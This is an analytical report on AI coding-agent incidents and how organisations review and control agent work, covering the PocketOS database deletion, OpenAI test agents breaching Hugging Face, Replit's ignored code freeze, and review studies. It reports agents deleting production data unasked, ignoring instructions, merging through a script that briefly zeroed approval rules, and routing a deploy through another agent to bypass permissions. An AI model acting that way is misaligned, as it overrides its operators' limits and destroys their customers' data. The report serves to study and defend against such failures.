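Futurism cautioned that Crane's story relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. But Railway confirms the important parts: the request, the token's powers and the missing delay. Only the motive rests on text the agent generated. In *Bad Vibes*, Alvim (2026) goes further than Futurism and argues that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard. This overstates the point, since the agent listed the commands correctly. The researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face also learned a good deal from agents' written reasoning, but those agents wrote it while they worked, so the researchers could compare it with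 what the agents did next.

One useful detail in the reply is its quotation of a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. Crane says this matches Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume does not involve it, so the quoted rule did not literally cover the deletion. No list of forbidden actions can include everything an agent might try, but a token without permission to delete rules out all deletions.

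### Who was responsible

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He pointed out that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, and that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what agents can do. He put off the question of the model's responsibility. Alvim blamed Crane alone and accused him of trying to pass responsibility for his own decisions to what Alvim calls high-tech autocomplete. Tom's Hardware took Railway's account to mean that the company accepted some of the blame.

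| Party | The case against it | The case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, which made the model | Its most capable model on offer deleted data that nobody had asked it to delete | Every model makes some mistakes, and others decide how much one mistake can destroy |
| Cursor, which made the coding tool | It advertised protection against destructive actions | It did not control what the token allowed |
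| Railway, which hosted the data | It left its delay out of the programming interface and made the broadest token the easiest to create | It offered narrower tokens and had documented that such deletions were permanent |
| PocketOS, the customer | It left a token within the agent's reach and had no recent backup elsewhere | It believed the token could only manage domains |

Alvim is right that PocketOS chose to run an agent on a machine that held a production token. PocketOS also accepted backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted with the volume. The rental companies had no say in either decision. But Crane could not easily have guessed that a token made for domains could erase a database, as Railway admits.

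Railway had the best opportunity to prevent the harm, because it already had the mechanism and could protect all its customers with one change. It made that change within days of the story becoming public. Railway was also encouraging customers to use AI agents with its service. Crane says it had promoted a new connection for AI tools the day before the deletion. Abdelwahab replies that this connection uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of actions, which would make it safer than the route the agent took.

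The case against Cursor is harder to judge. A company that advertises guardrails should expect customers to rely on them, and some will therefore take fewer precautions. However, the deletion was an ordinary web request, and a filter inside the coding tool would have had to recognise what the request would do at Railway, which Railway's own system could easily identify. Crane similarly wrote that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in tokens and in the systems that carry out deletions.

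He also asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a message to a person's phone. This would have prevented the deletion, whereas a delay only makes it reversible. But a confirmation step would also break scripts that delete temporary storage many times a day. Railway chose the delay, which lets those scripts keep running.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

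A 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices in time. PocketOS noticed at once because its service stopped working. A company that lost a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon might not look for it until Monday, after the 48 hours had passed.

The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with a database login can empty every table without deleting the volume, in which case Railway's queue of pending deletions would hold nothing to restore and the data could be recovered only from a backup.

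A backup can survive an agent's mistake only if it is somewhere the agent's credential can't reach. This usually means a different account or provider, with a login that isn't stored on the machines where agents work. Users on Railway's forum quickly drew this conclusion. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread started by sungkhum, one customer reported adding another form of backup to the standard ones after reading Crane's post, and another asked for tokens with narrower powers.

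The time between backups limits how much data a company can lose. With a daily copy, it loses at most one day's data, and half a day's on average if an accident is equally likely at any hour. PocketOS faced losing three months of data until Railway recovered it. A daily copy with another provider would have given the rental companies nearly all their bookings on Saturday morning, though it would not have kept the service running that Friday.

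Similar losses have continued since Railway's fix. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, and that backups restored only part of the data. That autumn, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Railway's delay protects only data stored with Railway, so companies that store their data elsewhere have to arrange the same protection themselves.

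## Why organisations work around their own controls

Before PocketOS lost its database, Railway had heard from a customer who lost data through the same interface. In most of the incidents described so far, somebody had an earlier warning, and the organisation often took weeks to stop the problem for good. The table shows the number of days from the first warning to effective containment.

| Incident | Control that failed | Earlier warning | Days to effective containment |
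|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Sandbox | A team saw agents online without permission | 55 (26 May to 20 July) |
| Cline, 2026 | Release approval | Khan's report | 47 (1 January to 17 February) |
| Aqua Security, 2026 | Credential rotation | The company knew of the theft | At least 21 (1 to 22 March) |
| LiteLLM, second attack, 2026 | Two-person release rule | Staff flagged the leaked key | About 145 (late May to 21 October) |
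| xAI's leaked key, 2025 | Access to private models | Automatic alert to the employee | At least 59 (2 March to 30 April) |
| xAI's prompt, May 2025 | Review of changes | The unreviewed change in February | Unknown |
| METR, 2026 | Login check | Unusual errors, easy to misread | At most about 21 |
| Replit, 2025 | Code freeze | The agent had ignored earlier freezes | Unknown |
| Amazon, 2025 | Second person's approval | None confirmed | Not applicable |
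| PocketOS and Railway, 2026 | Delay before deletion | Another customer's loss | At most 18 (13 April to 1 May) |

The figures depend on the start date. Counting from the 27 June alert instead of the May sighting would cut OpenAI's total to 23 days.

The totals also combine two kinds of delay: the time before a company acted and the time lost to an incomplete repair. A theory about why people ignore warnings does not explain the second kind. Cline did nothing for 39 days, then spent eight days wrongly believing that it had revoked every exposed credential. OpenAI took its package server offline after 40 days and needed another 15 to cut the test environment off from it. Aqua's whole delay came from an incomplete repair, whereas xAI's 59 days passed before its security team heard of the leak.

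The cases differ in other ways too. Amazon is among the world's largest companies, while PocketOS is small enough that its founder spent a Saturday rebuilding customers' bookings by hand. Outsiders attacked Cline, Aqua and LiteLLM, but nobody attacked Replit, Amazon or PocketOS. In OpenAI's case, the intrusion came from its own test runs. Some weaknesses were deliberate choices, such as OpenAI's shared credential and LiteLLM's relaxed laptop rule, while others were oversights, such as Cline deleting the wrong token.

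### When nothing bad happens

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. She expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found from the records that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it. Engineers knew that hot gas was damaging the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. They made repairs, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

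Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later chapter that also covers the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, describes how engineers came to discount danger signals. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the fault. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others became so frequent that engineers took them to mean the shuttle was performing as predicted.

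A run of successes is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle flew 24 times without a fatal failure before the Challenger disaster. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the probability of 24 successes in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96^24).

METR's staff had grown used to spurious errors and so missed a theft, which closely matches Vaughan's description of routine signals. So does Lemkin's decision to keep his live database connected after Replit's agent had ignored earlier freezes. OpenAI's case fits less well. Its restart on 7 July resembles NASA's response to mixed signals, since staff had made a repair and believed it would hold. But NASA's habits formed over years of shared reviews, whereas OpenAI's warnings came within seven weeks and reached different people. OpenAI's staff also did not treat the takeover of the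 server as normal, since they took it offline within hours.

The NASA staff Vaughan studied believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed the rules. Her phrase "normalisation of deviance" describes their situation, although people often use it to mean that staff became careless about rules. The person who bypassed xAI's prompt review is therefore a poor example of her theory, unless doing so had already become accepted practice there, which nobody has reported.

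Australian infrastructure companies provide better evidence of normalisation in the use of AI. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without an employer's approval. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 people, mostly senior managers, at 27 organisations in energy, communications, and water and sewerage. Participants at 26 of the organisations described shadow AI as common, and some estimated that 80 or 90% of staff used it. The one exception had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively.

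Staff had put engineering drawings and regulatory submissions into public chatbots, and one organisation's monitoring had recorded more than 1,300 possible data leaks in a month. Managers often tolerated this because they had seen no serious harm. One said they had "not seen enough risk yet" to justify drastic enforcement. Several also feared that a ban would push staff onto personal phones, which the company could not monitor, so tolerance was sometimes deliberate.

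Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues conclude that repeated harmless breaches shift what an organisation considers acceptable. Their interviews make this plausible, but took place at a single point in time, so the study could not track the shift. The usage estimates are managers' impressions. Participants also reported no unapproved use of agents, so the study is better evidence about data leaks than about accidents like the one at PocketOS.

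### Pressure towards the boundary

Controls can also weaken without anyone deciding that a breach is safe. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) draws on decades of research into industrial accidents to describe three limits on work: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, which together move everyday practice towards the limit of safety.

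Layered defences can hide this movement. If people break one safeguard while the others still hold, nothing visible happens, so they do not learn how close they have come to an accident. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable each made sense to the people responsible, but none of those people could see the combined effect.

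LiteLLM's second attack fits this account best. Pressure to deliver daily bug fixes led the company to relax its office-laptop rule, which removed the attacker's last obstacle. The unrevoked key, however, had provided the first opening. Amazon's target of having 80% of developers use AI every week is also the kind of pressure Rasmussen described, but no published evidence links it to the engineers' decision to let Kiro work without a second person's approval.

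The theory that organisations work around their controls because of pressure to save money and effort is hard to disprove. Nearly every company feels that pressure, including those that have had no incident, so finding it after an accident proves little. A fairer test would compare teams under different deadlines, or follow one team as its workload changed. The published incident accounts don't allow either comparison.

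Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies. If an organisation widens its safety margin, people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. A safety campaign works only while it continues to counter the pressure of daily work. He preferred to make the limits visible and let people practise working near them. For example, when a customer creates a token, a hosting company could list everything the token can delete. Crane might then have seen that his token for web domains could also erase his database.

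### The cost of following the rules

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) examines the same problem from the employee's point of view. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. Their reasons concerned the drawbacks and benefits they expected, both for themselves and for the company. The paper proposes that employees will put only a limited amount of effort into security and stop complying when the rules demand more. Managers should therefore budget that effort as they would money.

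*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company. Thirteen participants described people using colleagues' logins because getting their own took too long. In one case, a new team member waited about four months for access and received it when he was about to leave. Other employees copied files to their laptops because the network was slow. Yet 108 of the 118 participants said they took active steps to protect information, so indifference is an unlikely explanation for the workarounds. Participants had answered an invitation in a company newsletter, so the sample may overrepresent people who care about security.

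This account explains shared and overly broad credentials well. Railway made its most powerful token the easiest one to create, and OpenAI's shared login saved its staff from issuing thousands of separate ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports a 2026 survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies. In it, 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended, and about a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. 1Password commissioned the survey and has an interest in the results because it sells tools for managing credentials, but the findings agree with the earlier interviews.

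When a company responds to an incident with more rules, each new approval uses part of the budget, leaving employees less effort for existing ones. Amazon's temporary requirement for extra approvals and documentation may have prevented mistakes while making engineers less careful elsewhere, but the company has published nothing that would show whether this happened.

Removing the vulnerable jobs took at most 30 minutes, so the amount of work involved does not explain Cline's delay. It does not explain the failed rotation either, because that was a mistake rather than a shortcut.

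The theory also assumes that people think about security and decide what it is worth. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, suggest that people may not think about it when it matters. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and AI coding assistants, then watched 14 of them use an assistant on a programming task. The tasks included building a feature for updating user profiles and fixing a fault that mixed up users' files. The instructions deliberately did not mention security, so the researchers could see whether the engineers raised it themselves.

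None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, although another passage in the paper implies that two did. Only two found security problems that the instructions had not mentioned. One noticed that the generated code would let any user edit someone else's profile, and the other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The engineers had just discussed security in the interview, so they had more reason than usual to think of it.

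The sample was small, and no participant had more than five years' experience. No comparison group worked without an assistant, so the study can't show that the assistants caused the omissions. One engineer said he would not have accepted the same result in his actual job. Still, the engineers failed to apply what they knew, which suggests that training alone may not prevent such omissions. Several had devised their own precautions, such as removing an agent's permission to change files, without formal guidance from their employers.

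### Problems that each team sees in part

A warning can also fail because the people who understand it don't make the decision. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it. Senior managers at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, which nobody had concealed, but they relied on project engineers to judge the danger, and every level of review built on the judgement of the level below.

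The leaders who considered OpenAI's restart on 7 July did not know what other staff had learned about the message board. This gap in knowledge explains the decision better than habit or the burden of compliance does. It does not explain the advice of 27 June, because the responders who gave it had traced the activity themselves.

Divided ownership explains the response to Khan's report to Cline less easily, because the report described the whole flaw and nobody had to combine scattered clues. If divided ownership was to blame, the problem was that nobody had the job of answering the report. xAI's leaked key fits the explanation better, because the automatic alert went to the employee and not to the security team.

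AI agents make ownership harder to settle, because the person who gives an agent access may not be the one who gives it a task. In the 1Password survey, respondents disagreed about who is held accountable when an agent causes harm, and 65% thought it should be someone else. Five per cent said the agent was accountable. Jason Meller, a vice-president at 1Password, told Help Net Security that responsibility should rest with whoever authorised the access. That would give each credential a clear owner, but it could be unfair when a supplier misdescribes what a credential allows, as Crane's experience with Railway suggests.

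### Hindsight, novelty and understaffing

All these explanations rely on hindsight. Vaughan stressed that NASA's danger signals looked clear only afterwards, when investigators could pick them out. Rasmussen noted that real work never follows written instructions exactly, which is why civil servants can protest by obeying every rule. After an accident, an investigator can therefore always find someone who broke a rule, even if colleagues broke it every day without harm.

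The table has the same weakness because it contains only incidents that became public. The Australian organisation recorded 1,300 events in a month, or about 43 a day. If one of them had preceded a disaster, it would look like an obvious warning in a report, even though it would have seemed ordinary at the time.

The defence that a problem was clear only in hindsight is a good one for METR's staff and a reasonable one for the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May. It is much weaker where someone had already identified the problem. Khan told Cline what the flaw was, GitGuardian told xAI's employee that a key had leaked, and LiteLLM's own staff marked a key for revocation.

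OpenAI's own explanation emphasises that its staff faced a new kind of agent behaviour that did not fit the company's existing incident categories. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) as much as of security. Engineers who expect a software fault or an outside attacker could easily be unsure how to respond to test agents leaving notes for each other.

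Novelty is a persuasive explanation for May, but by 5 July responders had found an unauthorised account on a compromised server, which any security team would recognise as an intrusion. Novelty also does not explain the delays at Cline, Aqua or xAI, where the problem was an ordinary exposed credential.

There is little independent evidence on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the earlier warnings.

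Understaffing may explain some of what the theories attribute to culture. A small team can miss an email or finish a rotation late without having accepted any risk. NASA cut its safety workforce even as it increased the number of shuttle flights, so understaffing and pressure to produce can be the same problem. Cline and xAI made their repairs quickly, so the work itself was small, but their teams may still have been understaffed. A busy team may fix a public embarrassment in minutes while hundreds of private reports wait. Outsiders could separate these explanations only if they knew how many alerts and reports each team handled and how many people it had. LiteLLM, xAI and OpenAI, the three companies with the longest measured delays, have not published these figures for the period in question.

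### The dispute over OpenAI's culture

Staff also have to be willing to raise concerns, and former employees have questioned whether OpenAI encourages this. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

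On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests above safety. Korbak, who considered communicating with METR part of the job, said the objection concerned how this was done.

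In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety objections or speaking out.

Former employees can describe pressures that never appear in an incident report, and Robinson's work gave him close knowledge of how the company presented its risks. But a word like "broken" does not identify which decision went wrong or how, so it cannot establish whether fear, poor communication or misjudgement led to the restart of 7 July. The dismissals came three months after the attack, so they cannot have silenced anyone before it. Both the researchers and OpenAI have a stake in the dispute.

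Employees who think their colleagues lost their jobs for disagreeing may keep quiet even if OpenAI's denial of that motive is true. But the fears of three dismissed researchers do not show how many current employees share them. An anonymous survey run by outsiders would help measure any chilling effect, as would a count of the concerns staff raised before and after October. The investigation's findings would bear on the separate question of whether the dismissals were justified.

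NASA's history suggests that who controls safety staff matters, as well as how managers treat them. After Challenger, a presidential commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and its local safety teams still got their money from the programmes they oversaw. Vaughan reports that the Columbia accident investigators found this arrangement still in place 17 years after Challenger.

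Employees who don't fear punishment may still stop speaking up if they think it makes no difference. Eight people in a study by Kirlappos and colleagues felt that the security concerns they reported went unnoticed, and one said that raising them "never" got anywhere. Even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct, its staff need to see that a reported concern can stop a test.

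## Making review work when AI writes most of the code

Staff who are willing to object to a bad change still have to notice it, and AI tools now write code faster than people can read it. At xAI, somebody bypassed the review of Grok's prompt, but code review can also fail when everyone follows the process. Agents produce more and longer changes, so reviewers skim them and still approve them. The colleague who submitted a change may be unable to explain it, because they didn't write it.

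### How much a team can read

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful reviewer reads 300 lines of code an hour and a team of ten has 400 working hours a week. If the team produces 5,000 lines a week, reviewing them takes about 17 hours, or 4% of its time. At 50,000 lines, review takes 167 hours, or 42%. If the team could spare only 80 hours, it would still approve every change, but reviewers would have to read 625 lines an hour, about twice the careful rate.

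Some companies have seen steeper growth. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reports, from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. For the invented team, a 45-fold increase would turn 5,000 lines into 225,000, which would take 750 hours to read, nearly twice the hours the team works. Code output is probably growing more slowly at most companies. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* says that merged changes on the company's busiest weekdays roughly doubled.

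Lines of code are a crude measure of review work, since a reviewer can skim a long test file but may need an hour for three lines that decide who can see customers' data. Reviewers also have to catch problems that a careful author might once have avoided, with less time per line. Bappy and colleagues, who watched engineers work with an AI assistant, concluded that thinking about security moves from writing code to reviewing it. Their participants also trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally.

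### What studies of AI-written changes found

Much of the research uses public projects on GitHub, where anyone can see proposed changes and the comments on them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews, and reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers got used to approving as their workload grew, so changes waited longer and then received less attention.

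The agents may also have improved, in which case approving more and commenting less would be sensible. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't rule this out. It is less likely that reviewers became more lenient in general, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the trend remained after allowing for the size of each change, but it used the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation.

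*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging trend. In its sample, the share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. Both findings could be true, because more changes may get a human reviewer while reviewers look less closely.

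The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues note that agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. The second definition suits code review better, because the review rule is meant to bring in somebody other than the person who wanted the change.

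A recorded review may not involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about 71% of agent-written changes had a recorded review, but in 57.6% of those cases only AI agents had taken part. People had therefore taken part in recorded reviews of about 30% of all agent-written changes, though they may have read others without commenting. A review posted from a person's account may also be written by AI. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that in one project, crewAI, a maintainer's account had posted AI-written reviews on 220 of 283 agent-written changes. On 162 of them, nobody else except the author had commented.

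Maintainers turn down many agent-written changes. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that where the same maintainers dealt with both kinds, someone other than the author approved 35% of agent-written changes and 53% of human-written ones. In five projects, maintainers merged 41% of agent-written changes and 80% of human-written ones. Yet *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites research in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of agent-assisted changes and merged more than half of those without further edits. Nearly all the agent-written changes in the five projects came from Devin, an agent that submits work through its own account. Maintainers may be more willing to accept a change when a developer they know submits it.

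Whether a change was accepted or rejected does not show how closely anyone read the code. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent-written changes (22%). *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers closed most rejected changes without commenting on any particular line. There is even less evidence on whether lighter review lets more defects through. To find out, researchers would have to track approved changes in production.

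### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse a single action, such as running a command, before an agent takes it. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

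Nearly all prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. One prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real developers may do better, but even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

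People also get annoyed by permission prompts and switch them off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed almost any command to run.

Since 14 August, a classifier has checked the agent's actions by default in new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. The classifier is a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, and it blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In the experiment it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of those it missed, so asking them as well would have raised the total to just under 90%. Cursor, whose tool PocketOS was using, has built a similar classifier.

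Anthropic was testing a product it sells, and clearly dangerous commands are the easy ones to catch. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed about nine (17%). In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

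People seem to pay more attention when approving a plan than when approving a single action. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down as a matter of taste, but a person who rejects a plan has at least considered it. A company is more likely to get human judgement by asking someone to approve a plan to change a production database than by asking about each of the fifty commands that follow.

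### Merge rules that bind administrators

Many code-hosting systems let administrators merge a change without the required approval. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows what happened when Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, removed that exemption. Manji, the company's technical lead, analysed all 786 changes it merged between July and mid-October 2026. The company wanted each change to have a passing test and an approval from somebody other than its author, both for the exact version merged.

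While administrators could ignore the rule, only 103 of 391 merges (26%) met it. The tests had passed in nearly every case, but the approval was usually missing. On 3 October, a change to a setting, which takes minutes to make, applied the rule to everyone. Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges into the main version met it.

But for 71 of those 263 merges, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Some of these approvals passed on Manji's decision and others were the agent's own, but no record shows which. Critics of mandatory sign-off say it becomes a formality, and they are partly right here, because the rule, like LiteLLM's, required two accounts rather than two people.

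The agents could also change the rule, because Manji's account had administrator rights. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. As with Lemkin's code freeze on Replit, telling an agent not to act did not stop it. In August, an agent merged two changes after Manji had told it to do research and take no action.

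Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from a list of named people, and letting only people change the merge settings. These measures address the weakness directly, but Bashi AI still had not adopted them three days after the study period ended, so their effect there is unknown.

Conditional approvals can also let problems through. One of Bashi AI's engineers approved two changes on condition that somebody first fixed a misleading figure. The system recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. A reviewer who has a condition should withhold approval until the author has met it.

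### Emergencies

A review rule that applies to everyone can delay an urgent fix. Companies can allow for this with an emergency process that lets one person merge a change immediately, records who merged it and why, and requires a second person to review it afterwards.

Bashi AI used something like this during a security clean-up that began on 30 September. Scripts lifted the merge rule before individual merges and restored it straight after. In the five days from 28 September, 17 of the company's 59 merges broke the rule, 16 of them under the recorded emergency. Colleagues later approved 13 of the 17 changes but never reviewed the other four. The merge script also misread the test results and logged four changes as passing, although three had failed and the fourth had not been tested before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and also failed on the main version, so the changes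 may have been harmless, but with the rule suspended, no other check could catch the script's mistake.

An emergency path should therefore waive the approval but keep the tests, and a named person should be able to override a particular test that is broken. The later review needs a deadline and somebody to chase it. It is also worth counting how often people use the path. At Bashi AI, more than a quarter of that week's merges went through it, which is reasonable for a short clean-up but would make the rule close to optional if it went on for months.

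### More scrutiny for riskier changes

A team that can't read every change has to decide which ones to read. Anthropic's Claude Code team sorts changes into three levels of risk, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's own account.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features only staff can use | None, if the automated checks pass |
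| Medium | Ordinary product changes, system prompts, the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases with a fixed requirement | Two |

Sorting the code by risk can save a lot of time. Suppose that 10% of the 50,000 lines are high-risk and need two readers, 30% are medium-risk and need one, and the rest need none. Reading time falls from 167 hours to 83.

It also helps with the complaint that sign-off turns senior staff into a bottleneck. Two senior engineers have 80 working hours a week between them, so they could not read all 50,000 lines. If one of them reads each high-risk change and colleagues do the remaining reviews, the two engineers need about 17 of those hours. Amazon's temporary rule for systems that directly affect shoppers also concentrated scrutiny on the code where a mistake would do the most harm.

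Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the team also relies on AI review, automated tests and gradual releases, so it is unclear from these figures how much the sorting contributed. The number of reversals may also have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes than before.

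A change can get the wrong risk level. At Anthropic, one classifier assigns the level, and a second can flag a change for human review even when its level doesn't require it. But some dangerous changes look routine, like the outdated lines about tone that reached Grok in July 2025.

For this reason, system prompts, permissions and the settings of the publishing pipeline should each have a named owner who must approve every change, whatever the classifier decides. Claude Ship, which Anthropic released for testing in November 2026, makes the need clearer. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) explains that it lets Claude approve routine changes under a policy that the team keeps in a file alongside its code. Anyone who can edit that file can decide which later changes need a person's approval, so an agent should never be able to approve an edit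 to it. No published study seems to have compared teams with and without named owners, so the case for them rests on this kind of reasoning. Each owner also needs a deputy so that changes don't have to wait when the owner is on holiday.

### Smaller changes

Reviewers generally find short changes easier to understand, and a team can reverse one without losing much other work. It is less clear whether splitting up a change reduces the number of faults. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that Anthropic's AI reviewer found an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50. At that rate, twenty changes of 50 lines would produce ten findings, compared with 7.5 for a single large change. The reviewer may find more when it has less to read, which would be a reason to prefer smaller changes, but the averages aren't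 enough to tell whether this explains the difference.

Splitting a change can also make its combined effect harder to see. At Bashi AI, agents built a redesign as eight linked changes, and an engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. They totalled 1,325 lines in 56 files, which would take more than four hours to read at 300 lines an hour. The engineer may have read some of the code earlier, and had AI agents to draft the reviews. An agent then folded seven of the changes into the eighth. Because this altered the eighth change, the merge rule cancelled its approval, and the engineer had to approve the combined version before it could enter the main codebase. Teams that split up large changes need this final approval, and the reviewer should use it to judge the change as a whole.

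### AI reviewers as first readers

In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic wrote that its customers' changes often got "skims rather than deep reads". It built a group of agents that look for bugs in each change, check one another's findings and post the results for the human reviewer. Within Anthropic, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and ITPro reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The tool therefore finds real problems without wasting much of people's time, but these figures don't show how many problems it misses.

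Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a large benefit for a check that needs little human time, but about two-thirds of those bugs would still have got through. Clinton also cites Intercom, a software company that lets AI approve 19% of its changes. Intercom's deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much the AI reviewers contributed.

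An AI reviewer may miss the same things as the AI that wrote the code. Clinton argues that several agents with narrow tasks don't share biases and blind spots. Separate tasks do help if one agent overlooks something or is manipulated by an attacker. But if the same model writes the code and does all the reviews, its training could make every agent miss the same flaw, and adding more copies won't fix that. Using a model from another developer should reduce the overlap in blind spots, as should conventional scanning tools, which Anthropic also uses.

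People can add something different by checking a change against things outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. Both of Bashi AI's engineers told their manager, Manji, that their reviews mattered when they did this. One of them ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. Reviews that only repeated those checks added little. The sample is small, and both engineers were answering their own manager, but their answers suggest a sensible division of labour in which AI reads every line and people test whether the change does what its author says.

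Human approval can also stop an agent from getting around its limits. An agent at Anthropic diagnosed faults in production but had no permission to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent, which could write code, to push the fix. Clinton says a human review step caught this, as the company had intended.

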